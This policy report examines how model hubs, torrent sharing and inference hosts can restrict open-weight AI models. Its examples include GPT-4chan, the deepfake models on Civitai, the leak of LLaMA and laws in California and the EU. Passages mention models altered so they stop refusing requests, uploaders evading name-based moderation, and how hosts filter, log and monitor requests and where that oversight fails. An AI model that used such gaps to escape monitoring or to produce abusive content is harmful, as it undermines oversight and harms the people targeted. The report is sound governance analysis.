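### What hubs do and how concentrated they are

Before model hubs, developers posted models in scattered places, and users struggled to find one that worked with their software, according to Hugging Face researchers quoted in *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024). A hub gives each model a page with a description and a version history, and lets users search all the pages at once.

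Hugging Face also offers one-click deployment, which starts a model on a rented cloud machine. Its "Spaces" are small web apps that let people try a model. Many programs fetch models from Hugging Face automatically through its free software library, so removing a model can break those programs as well as take down the model's page.

Hugging Face is the dominant general hub. In July 2026 it had 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). In August 2023 it had about 300,000 models.

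Shares of downloads are harder to establish because hubs count them differently. Hugging Face shows a model's downloads over the past month, while Civitai, a hub for image models, shows them over the model's lifetime. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports both figures for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of open image models. These had 6.7 million downloads a month on Hugging Face and 12.4 million in total on Civitai. At that rate, downloads from Hugging Face would pass Civitai's lifetime total in under two months. But the two samples were filtered differently, and Hugging Face's count may include automated requests.

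Web traffic estimates for 2023 give Civitai 25 to 30 million visits a month and Hugging Face about 18 million. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, reported 11 to 12 million monthly users in the European Union that August, but it mainly hosts ordinary software. ModelScope is in China and could host a model that American hubs refuse, which matters more here than its share of downloads.

### From a warning to a ban

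Gorwa and Veale found that hubs hesitate to remove a model that has any plausible good use, and usually prefer to make it harder to access. The table lists the hubs' options from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | What the hub does | What a determined person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Adds a notice to the model's page | Download the model as before |
| Disabled demo | Turns off the trial window and one-click deployment | Run the model on their own or rented machines |
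| Delisting | Leaves the model out of search results and popularity lists | Follow a direct link |
| Gated access | Requires an account, a licence agreement or the developer's approval | Give details that the hub may not check |
| Removal | Blocks the files | Look for a copy elsewhere |
| Account ban | Blocks the uploader | Open another account |

Some gates on downloads are much stricter than others. In 2018 GitHub began asking people to log in before they could download a popular face-swapping tool, and it seems to have dropped even that requirement the next year. When Meta released Llama 2, it gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses, and only users with those addresses could download the weights from the model's page there. Hugging Face also lets any developer require contact details from users. It did not verify those details when Gorwa and Veale were writing, and they suggest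 that the requirement may be little more than "friction theatre". Even a strict gate controls only the first download, since an approved user can pass the file on.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had no content policy for models when it faced its first big controversy. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for far-right hate. He used the model to run a bot that posted more than 30,000 messages on the board, then published it on Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. A student who entered harmless text into the demo got a racial slur on the first attempt.

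Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the demo and one-click deployment. The staff eventually blocked all access. One of them explained that they had found no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers might have used this one to study or detect hateful text. The block also did little to stop anyone from making another, because the original model and the collection of posts were both public, but it kept a ready-made version away from people who would not have made their own.

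Hugging Face published rules for comments and discussions that August, but for models it only asked for feedback. It did not apply a single list of restrictions to both until June 2023.

### GitHub's rules for hacking tools and deepfakes

GitHub had faced a similar dispute in 2021, when it removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws. But security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available, and many of them protested the removal, partly because Microsoft owned GitHub.

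GitHub first proposed to remove any malware tool that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, it chose a narrower rule that applies only when attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. A hub with the same rule for AI would keep hosting a model that was good at hacking, such as K3.1 Pro, unless somebody was using the hub itself in an attack.

GitHub was stricter with DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The creator withdrew it after an outcry, but other people reconstructed the model and posted it on GitHub, which took the copies down. GitHub left up the face-swapping tool, which people also use for jokes and political satire. But its enforcement against DeepNude was patchy, and several imitations were still on the site in autumn 2023.

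Hubs also have to decide whose complaints to accept. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, because the licence of the underlying software banned political uses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the hub still had models that imitated President Biden in much the same way. Hugging Face later said that the software's rights holder had requested the removal. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether there had been official pressure. In 2021 Chinese authorities asked GitHub to remove similar Xi models, and it apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

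### Civitai and models of real people

Most of the files in dispute at Civitai are LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt an image model to a particular style or person. The site had almost no moderation when it opened in late 2022. By mid-2023 it had banned sexual or suggestive images of real people and required that they be shown in clothes that would meet a "conservative high school dress code".

The rule applied to images on the site, not to what people made with a model after downloading it. Civitai also promised that human reviewers would check new images from any model of a real person, but only if the uploader had labelled the model as depicting a real person. One user wrote of spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case Civitai deleted them.

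Hawkins and colleagues found that by December 2024 Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face that they studied more closely, 96% depicted women. Some models needed only 20 pictures of the person, according to their creators.

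The researchers generated no images, so they could not measure how many of these models people used for pornography. About 15% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but uploaders had good reason to leave such words out. A model did not strictly break Civitai's rules as long as its sample images were clean.

A fairly small group uploaded most of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 posted just one model each, and the other 1,407 posted 96% of the total. The most active uploader posted 975. Banning the busiest accounts would have been much quicker than examining every file, although their owners could then have opened new accounts.

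Civitai did better when its rules covered the models themselves. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse imagery and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues searched names and descriptions and found no models designed to produce photorealistic children, although this method would miss a model whose name and description hid its purpose.

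In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

Users had already begun copying these models of real people. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. They had names such as "Test model", so searching the hub for a celebrity's name would not find them. The people archiving the models ran a separate website where others could look up a deleted model and find its new address.

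That is about one in ten of the models Civitai deleted. The ban therefore seems to have made most of them harder to get, though nobody knows how many people kept private copies or shared them elsewhere.

Hugging Face could probably have caught many of the copies with a blocklist of file hashes. The Zurich researchers had the hash of every deleted file, and the archivists' website accepted the same hashes. Changing a file would defeat the blocklist, but people trying to preserve a collection have little reason to change its files.

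A few accounts had apparently uploaded much of the archive. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described sending Hugging Face a list of models that broke its rules. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the busiest uploaders.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A moderator can usually decide whether a picture breaks the rules by looking at it, but can learn very little from a weights file without running the model. Even then, the output depends on the prompt.

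Gorwa and Veale suggest that a hub could judge a model by what its developer intended, what people have done with it, or what it can do. Intentions are the easiest to check because the hub can read the model's name and description, but the Civitai archivists got past that check with a bland file name. Misuse mostly happens on other people's computers, where the hub can't see it. Judging capability requires testing, and a strict standard would probably rule out most good image models, because many of them can produce a fake nude.

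LoRAs are especially awkward to test, because they do nothing without a larger model. The same add-on might produce ordinary portraits with one image model and pornography with another. Transformer found that most of the files it examined were made for particular pornographic image generators. A hub that tested them with a standard model could easily have missed the problem.

A model can also contain illegal material that the hub doesn't know about. Language models memorise parts of their training data. GPT-J, the model Kilcher used, memorised at least 1%. British law on child abuse images covers data that someone could convert into a realistic fake photograph, and Gorwa and Veale think that some image models would meet that definition.

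The number of uploads also makes testing difficult. Hugging Face's collection grew by about 2.6 million models between August 2023 and July 2026, or roughly 2,400 a day. If each test took an hour, the company would need about 300 people testing models eight hours a day, seven days a week. Civitai had fewer than ten reported employees in 2023.

A hub could limit its testing to the largest models. Renting the 14 H200s that K3 needs would cost about $42 an hour at three dollars per chip-hour, which is trivial for a company like Hugging Face. Specialists who can tell whether a model would help with a serious cyberattack cost far more, but models on the scale of K3 are released rarely enough to make such testing realistic. This approach would miss small harmful models, such as a LoRA fine-tuned to generate images of somebody's classmate.

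Reviewing even a single file can take a lot of expert time. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the American recording industry complained that it broke copyright protection. GitHub restored the program the next month, apparently on legal advice that it did not break that protection, and set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers.

### Demos on the hub's own machines

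Spaces should be easier to moderate because they run on machines that Hugging Face provides. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for prohibited material, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

Reading the code would not reveal a filter elsewhere in Hugging Face's systems, so the researchers also tested the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. Seven of the nine models undressed a computer-generated person when asked.

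They then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% involved a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, because people who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again. Either way, Hugging Face's ban on sexual images without consent did not keep such requests off its Spaces.

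Officials responded to the findings within days. In a letter published on 30 July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face how it had reviewed such tools before they went public. The European Commission said it was examining the report, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

### A Californian law that names hubs

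AB 853, which California enacted in 2025, places a duty directly on hubs. It defines a hosting platform as a website or app that lets Californians download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, whether or not they pay, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). From 1 January 2027, such a platform must not "knowingly make available" a system that fails to add the disclosures required by state law (AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*). Platforms that break this rule face the same liability as AI companies under the existing AI Transparency Act, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

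The disclosures identify content as AI-generated. One is a visible label that the user can choose to include. The other is a hidden mark that should be very hard to remove, as far as technically possible. Requiring the hidden mark is awkward for open weights because the program that runs a model often adds it, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them with a different program.

It is also unclear how many models the duty covers. The existing act applies to companies whose systems have more than a million monthly users, according to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. The sentence about hubs does not repeat that limit, so read literally it could cover a student's image model. But a court might well decide that a model lacks disclosures only if its maker was required to add them.

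The word "knowingly" protects a hub that has never examined a model, which gives hubs a reason not to examine them. It also fits the recommendation in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) that legal duties for open software should match what a company actually knows and controls. In any case, the rule is about labels, so a hub could obey it and still offer a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

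### European duties

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers hubs as hosting services. A hub is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. A complaint has to be specific enough for a careful company to recognise the problem without a detailed legal investigation. This standard works for a stolen photograph but is much harder to apply to a model that only might produce something illegal.

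The DSA's heaviest duties, such as assessing risks to society, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub was well below that in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller still. They argue that this threshold suits social media better than hubs, whose relatively few users build products that reach many more people.

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. A hub that only stores other people's models fits neither role well. Gorwa and Veale note that it might count as a distributor, but that this would conflict with the rules that protect hosts from liability. The authorities that enforce the act can still order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate.

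The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), both bans take effect on 2 December 2026. They apply to systems built to make such material. They also apply where such output is foreseeable and users can produce it repeatedly without significant technical changes, unless the provider has taken reasonable safety measures. The AI Act's fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

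The Next Web argued in July that bans of this kind target apps and leave the underlying models online. The objection still has some merit, because the AI Act treats a model as only one part of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. A Hugging Face Space has an interface, so it is probably a system and its creator is probably the provider. A LoRA on a download page is much less clearly covered, and the bans place no explicit duty on the hub that stores it. A takedown order may therefore matter more to Hugging Face than the threat of a fine.

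### Whom a hub can stop

A law-abiding company wants the audience that a large hub provides. Hugging Face could probably get most companies to publish safety tests by making it a condition of hosting their models, without waiting for a new law. A company that refused could still publish its weights on its own website, so the condition would work best on companies that were already almost willing to comply.

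An anonymous uploader depends on a hub more than on any chip maker or cloud provider. Removing a model file takes away its easiest route to the public, and even delisting it would put off many casual users. The Civitai archive shows that organised users can get around removals in a few weeks if another hub does not check what they upload. Hubs would make this much harder if they shared lists of removed models, compared fingerprints and banned repeat uploaders, but wrong matches could harm some uploaders.

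A laboratory with a protective government can use a hub at home. If Hugging Face had refused to host Kimi K3, users could have downloaded it from ModelScope and uploaded copies to Hugging Face, which would have had to keep looking for them. Moonshot would still have lost some convenience and publicity among Western developers. In September, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could cause the same loss for every Chinese laboratory at once, including those whose models are harmless.

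## Copies that survive removal

If every model hub refused to host a model, people who already had the file could still share it directly. Most would probably use BitTorrent, a file-sharing system best known for film and music piracy.

### Sharing a file without a host

A web address points to a location, such as a page on Hugging Face, and stops working when the host deletes the file. BitTorrent instead identifies a file by its contents. A program cuts the file into pieces, calculates a hash of each piece, and lists the hashes. The hash of that list is the file's identifier, and any copy with the same contents matches it.

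Someone who wants the file gives the identifier to a BitTorrent program, which looks for other users sharing it through a tracker (a server that lists who is sharing what) or a directory spread across users' computers. The program fetches different pieces from different people, checks each piece against its hash, and shares the pieces it has while it waits for the rest. Users who share a complete copy are called seeders.

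Closing a tracker does little lasting damage because a file's identifier does not depend on the tracker. In *LibreAGI*, Park (2026) describes a members-only tracker for open models that publishes the hash of every file in its catalogue. If the site closed, another tracker could use those hashes to reconnect the people who still had the files.

### LLaMA and Mistral

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, and one person asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

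Later in March Meta sent copyright notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub took down a project that helped people download the weights, but the notices did not stop the torrents because neither company hosted them. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, which left Meta little reason to pursue copies of the old model.

Mistral, a French start-up, released its first model in September 2023 by posting a magnet link, a line of text containing a torrent's identifier, on Twitter. 404 Media reported in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* that the model would readily give users instructions for killing their wives.

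That December Mistral posted another link without explanation, to an 87-gigabyte model called Mixtral 8x7B, and published a description three days later. Willison (2023), in *Mixtral of experts*, called this "a neat marketing trick". Mistral released a 281-gigabyte model the same way in April 2024, and Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, described this method as the company's standard procedure. Twitter could have deleted the posts, but anyone who had seen a link could have posted it again.

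### What slows copying down

Large models take a long time to download. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes at exactly four bits each, and the actual file is a little larger. Downloading 1.4 terabytes at 100 megabits a second takes about 31 hours.

| Model | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87 GB | 1.9 hours | 12 minutes |
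| Mixtral 8x22B | 281 GB | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

The first upload can take even longer, because many home connections send data much more slowly than they receive it. A lone seeder uploading at 20 megabits a second would need about a week to send one full copy of K3. If they stopped before then, nobody else would have the whole model. A company with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send a copy in 21 minutes.

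A torrent also needs people willing to keep sharing it, called seeders. Pirate Face, a site that makes torrents of openly licensed models, advertises them as impossible to take down. But in September 2026 its home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, listed seven seeders for Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 7.3 million downloads, and what seems to be a single seeder for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Few people bother to seed a model they can get from Hugging Face, so a model's seeder count might rise quickly if the hub removed it.

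Popular torrents are much more likely to survive. If each person with a copy has a 5% chance of still sharing it a year later, the chance that at least one person is still sharing it is 40% for ten people and over 99% for 100.

To protect unpopular files, the tracker that Park describes gives members four times the usual credit for sharing the only remaining copy. At the end of November 2026 it listed 33 models totaling 936 gigabytes, less than K3 alone. People had altered 23 of these models to stop them refusing requests. Park could not check whether members were sharing the files. The original pages were all still on Hugging Face, so the archive had not yet had to replace anything.

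Users also have to find a torrent and decide whether to trust it. With K3, a user can check the files' hashes against those on Moonshot's page, but a leaked model has no official hashes.

Malware is a risk even on a large hub. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI release recorded 244,000 downloads, though not necessarily by 244,000 people, before it was removed from Hugging Face (CSO Online, *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads*, 2026). A November scan of all 3.27 million public models on the site found only five that hid a Windows trojan (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). Two of the five were advertised as "uncensored", the kind of model people might look for elsewhere if hubs banned it.

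### When infrastructure firms dropped Kiwi Farms

Nobody seems to have measured how much a takedown reduces the use of a model, but researchers have studied takedowns of other things. One of the largest involved Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, some of whose targets have killed themselves.

In August 2022 a Canadian transgender activist whom the forum's members had harassed began campaigning for technology firms to drop it. Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks meant to overload it, dropped it on 3 September, and DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, did the same two days later. Other firms followed, including several of the roughly 15 network operators at the top level of the internet. The forum went offline for about a week in September and another in October, but its owner got it running again both times.

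For *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson collected 10.1 million posts from Kiwi Farms' first decade and compared activity before and after Cloudflare's decision. Posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. About 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members, the 9% of users who had written 80% of the posts, stayed. Activity on the main rival forum did not change significantly, so there was no sign of a large move there, though many members used Telegram while Kiwi Farms was down.

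A forum is useful only while it is online and has other members, but a weights file keeps working on its owner's computer after every website has deleted it. Halving the visits to a model's page would therefore not halve the number of people who have the model. The loss of casual users seen with forums probably applies better to models, since someone with a passing interest may give up if the first link is dead.

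A worry with model takedowns is that the publicity could send more people to the remaining copies. After Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold and its visitors increased by about 85%. That spike lasted only a few days, but anyone who downloaded a model during a similar spike could keep it.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, a large site for fake pornography of real people, closed in May 2025. According to its notice, which NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quoted, the site closed because a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and lost data made it impossible to continue. Kiwi Farms, by contrast, had an owner who could rebuild it.

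Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for effects of the closure on three other sites. For each site, they combined activity in other pornographic sections to closely match activity in the deepfake section before the closure. They then used that combination to predict deepfake activity had the closure not happened. Over the next 23 weeks, a site they call Website A had an average of 737 more deepfake posts a week than predicted, and 111 more new contributors. Requests on 4chan also rose above the prediction, but that result is less reliable because 4chan had been offline for much of late April.

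Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved between sites instead of falling. They have fairly strong evidence that it did not fall on these sites, but weaker evidence that it moved there from MrDeepFakes. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images, a week before the closure, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two events. The rise on Website A had also already begun in March. MrDeepFakes had only about 48,700 media posts in the figures they cite, or 134 a week if spread over seven years. Its former users can hardly account for all of the 737 extra posts, so better and cheaper AI tools may explain much of the growth.

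Closing the site did not take those tools away from people who already had them. Removing a public model has the same limitation.

### Blocking one pirate site or 53

British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 piracy sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. After the Pirate Bay block, users went to other pirate sites or bypassed the block. After each of the two larger blocks, piracy fell and the affected users' visits to paid streaming services rose by 7% to 12%.

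*Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), a summary from the trade body of the film industry, which has an interest in such results, reports a 90% fall in visits to the 53 blocked sites and no increase at unblocked ones. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018), an earlier version of the study, discloses that the researchers' centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, but states that the work was independent. The benefits may also fade. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* mentions research on the German site Kino.to and a later Italian study of more than two dozen sites, both of which found short-lived effects.

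Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites works because users have to find and learn to use an unfamiliar one. They also distinguish between removing links and removing files. Kino.to only linked to films, and new link sites replaced it. Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, and its closure increased legal sales of blockbuster films.

This suggests that a coordinated removal by many hubs could work, but that removal by Hugging Face alone probably would not. Blocking may deter model users less than film pirates, though. Film pirates want something new every week, so they run into the block repeatedly, while a model's user has to get past it only once, at least until a better model comes out. Film pirates also had good legal substitutes, and people who want a banned model for something that other models refuse to do may have none.

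### Removal within minutes, hours and months

Removal can fully succeed only if it happens before anyone has a complete copy. At 100 megabits a second, someone downloading K3 would have less than 3% of it after an hour, but a 200-megabyte LoRA would take only 16 seconds. To act that quickly, a hub would have to check fingerprints during the upload.

Copies of a model can survive even if its developer deletes it within hours. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hubs could still have limited its spread by removing those copies quickly.

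Months after a model's release, removing it mostly affects people who do not have it yet. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out in July 2026 that a company can run downloaded weights in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators would struggle to tell which model it was using. Officials reportedly hoped instead to use procurement rules and public pressure to persuade American firms to drop Chinese models. This could work on a company with government contracts, but has little effect on someone with a copy at home.

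### Who still depends on a hub

Microsoft voluntarily withdrew WizardLM 2, but copies still spread. A law-abiding company would also withdraw a model if a government ordered it to, so the government has to act before publication to keep that company's weights private.

Peer-to-peer sharing helps anonymous uploaders most, because they don't need a hub that could refuse them, but they still have to attract people who will keep sharing the file. A leaked frontier model would probably attract enough volunteers to survive, as LLaMA did, while an obscure altered version of Qwen might disappear when its uploader turned off their computer. Removal is therefore likely to be least effective against the models that governments most want to suppress.

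A laboratory protected by its government could seed its own torrents indefinitely and publish the official hashes on its website, which would solve most of the problems of speed and trust. But most people would still need an inference host to run a model as large as K3.

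## Hosting companies that run open-weight models for others

Few people who download Kimi K3 have a machine that can run it, but an inference host's customers need only an account. This gives hosts a lot of influence over who can use a very large model cheaply.

### How much memory K3 needs

To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in memory that the processor can read quickly. K3's released file is 1.56 terabytes. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each, but according to Runpod, a company that rents out AI servers, only K3's "experts" use the four-bit format, and the rest of the model uses 16 bits per parameter. Experts are blocks of the network that handle different tokens. K3 has 896 and sends each token through 16. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work in four-bit form, so users can't save space by shrinking a more precise original.

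K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but the next token may need different experts. A home computer could keep the experts on its disk and fetch them as needed, but slowly. Even at four bits per parameter, 104 billion parameters take up 52 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive reads about seven gigabytes a second, so each token would take more than seven seconds and a 500-token answer about an hour. Keeping the parameters that every token uses in ordinary memory might halve these times.

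A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 8 × 288 = 2,304 gigabytes of fast memory. K3 leaves about 740 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a free program for running models, calls this a tight fit. Eight of the slightly older B200s have 1,536 gigabytes, 25 too few to hold K3, so the model needs two of those servers. According to Nvidia, its own eight-chip B300 system draws about 14 kilowatts, far more than a household socket can supply.

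Runpod mentions a version of K3 compressed to 594 gigabytes, or about 1.7 bits per parameter. It would fit on two linked Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each, though the model would probably lose a good deal of its ability. Alpha Insights reported that an enthusiast ran the smaller Kimi K2.5 on such a pair at 24 tokens a second in January 2026.

### What it costs to run

An eight-chip B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States in April 2026 and about $1 million in China, where US rules restrict its sale, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Renting is much easier. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour, and a user can have K3 running within about an hour. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a whole server from $40,228 a month. At that rate, a US buyer would need almost 14 months of constant use to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity.

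K3 also runs on older chips. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran it on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, although vLLM's recommended hardware for the model did not include the H100.

Hosts are cheaper still for most customers because many people share each server. Willison found that on release day most hosts on OpenRouter charged $3 per million input tokens. A customer could send a host 24 million tokens for the price of an hour on Runpod's server, although the host would charge extra for output.

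| Way to use K3 | Approximate cost | Who can normally read the requests | What an outside company can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Cents per prompt | The host | The model or the customer's account |
| Rented server | $64 to $72 an hour | Only the customer | The server, if the provider learns of misuse |
| Own server | $550,000 | Only the owner | Very little after the sale |

### What runs on a laptop or phone

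Much smaller models have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best score on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptops' maximum memory stayed the same.

According to the investor Tunguz, a newer model that runs on a laptop, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, had scored 52 by August 2026, one point above the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. At four bits per parameter, Qwen3.8-27B needs about 14 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of K3's file size. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Qwen3.8-27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B at the top of their size class.

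Phones run even smaller models. The smallest versions of Google's Gemma 4 work entirely offline and can use tools, according to the blog post *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*.

These scores probably overstate the small models' abilities. Artificial Analysis tests full-precision versions on servers, and the compressed copy on a laptop usually does slightly worse. According to Epoch AI, developers are also more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a model running on a single gaming chip would match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. Qwen3.8-27B already matches it on the index, which suggests that the forecast was too cautious, that the index leaves out much of what large models do better, or both. A general score is also a poor guide to whether a laptop model could break into a company's network.

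### Who hosts open models

Moonshot sells access to K3 directly but has too few chips to meet demand. It had to pause new sign-ups after the launch, according to Interconnected. So it depends on other hosts, which range from the large American clouds to specialists that mostly sell AI computing.

The large clouds matter most for business customers. Moonshot held early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them host K3 in return for up to 30% of the revenue, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which drew on a Reuters report. They had not reached an agreement at the time. Moonshot has reportedly signed similar deals with smaller clouds, and the Chinese company Chinasoft International confirmed one in July, according to Outlook Business.

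Hosts rarely publish how many tokens they process for each model, so it is hard to establish their market shares or how much of a model's total use goes through them. For K3, the hosted share is probably very high, since analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few customers to run the model on their own infrastructure because of the cost. The share must be lower for a model like Qwen3.8-27B, which people can run at home, where their use is not counted.

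The supply of rented servers is far less concentrated than the supply of chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks prices at 75 providers. A government could probably persuade the three largest clouds to refuse a model, but it would have much more trouble finding every small company with a few dozen suitable chips.

K3's licence gives governments another way to restrict hosts because it requires larger ones to have a contract with Moonshot. Interconnected argues that this contract, which a free download doesn't involve, could make it easier for the United States to treat hosting K3 as a business transaction that it has the power to block.

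### A second set of rules

When a company offers a model as a service, customers have to follow the company's rules as well as the developer's licence. For example, NVIDIA offers K3 on a trial service with its own terms of use. NVIDIA can close the account of a customer who breaks those terms, even though the customer could still legally download the weights.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the point of use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, including identity checks, request logs, output filters and account suspension. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so it shows what large providers can do. A small host that competes on price may have far fewer of these measures in place.

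Some of these controls still work after somebody has fine-tuned a model to stop refusing requests, because a host can check inputs and outputs with a separate program that fine-tuning doesn't change. If the altered model wrote an attack, the host could still block the answer and suspend the account. Releasing the weights takes this power away from the developer, but a host can exercise it over its own customers.

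Monitoring by hosting companies has no equivalent on private hardware. Ansari writes that a model running on a consumer's machine has "no shared monitoring substrate", meaning that its requests don't pass through an outside company that could log them. Some networks split a single request across computers with many owners, so there may be no operator who sees enough of the request to judge it.

### Refusing, checking, filtering and logging

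A host's simplest option is to leave a model out of its catalogue. Hosts already leave out many altered models because they see little demand for them. Runpod's shared K3 service does not allow fine-tuning, so customers who want an altered version have to rent a server. A host that lets customers upload their own weights could check those weights against the fingerprints of banned models.

Customer checks are harder here than for large training runs. A host may have thousands of customers who each spend a few dollars, and many of them are programs sending requests. Checking a passport for every account would cost more than some accounts bring in. A host could reasonably ask for an email address and a payment card at first, and require proof of identity only from customers who send a lot of requests or ask for help with security testing.

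Because serious misuse is rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a host receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 would help with a real attack. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would come from security professionals, whose questions look much like an attacker's. Looking at an account's behaviour over several weeks should work better than judging each request alone, but it requires the host to keep logs.

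OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps its standard ones for 90, according to Ansari. If investigators traced an attack to either company two months later, Google might still have the record, but OpenAI would normally have deleted it. Some customers can also arrange for OpenAI to keep nothing. Prompt logs reveal much more about people than chip-use records do, and privacy is one of the main reasons companies choose open models.

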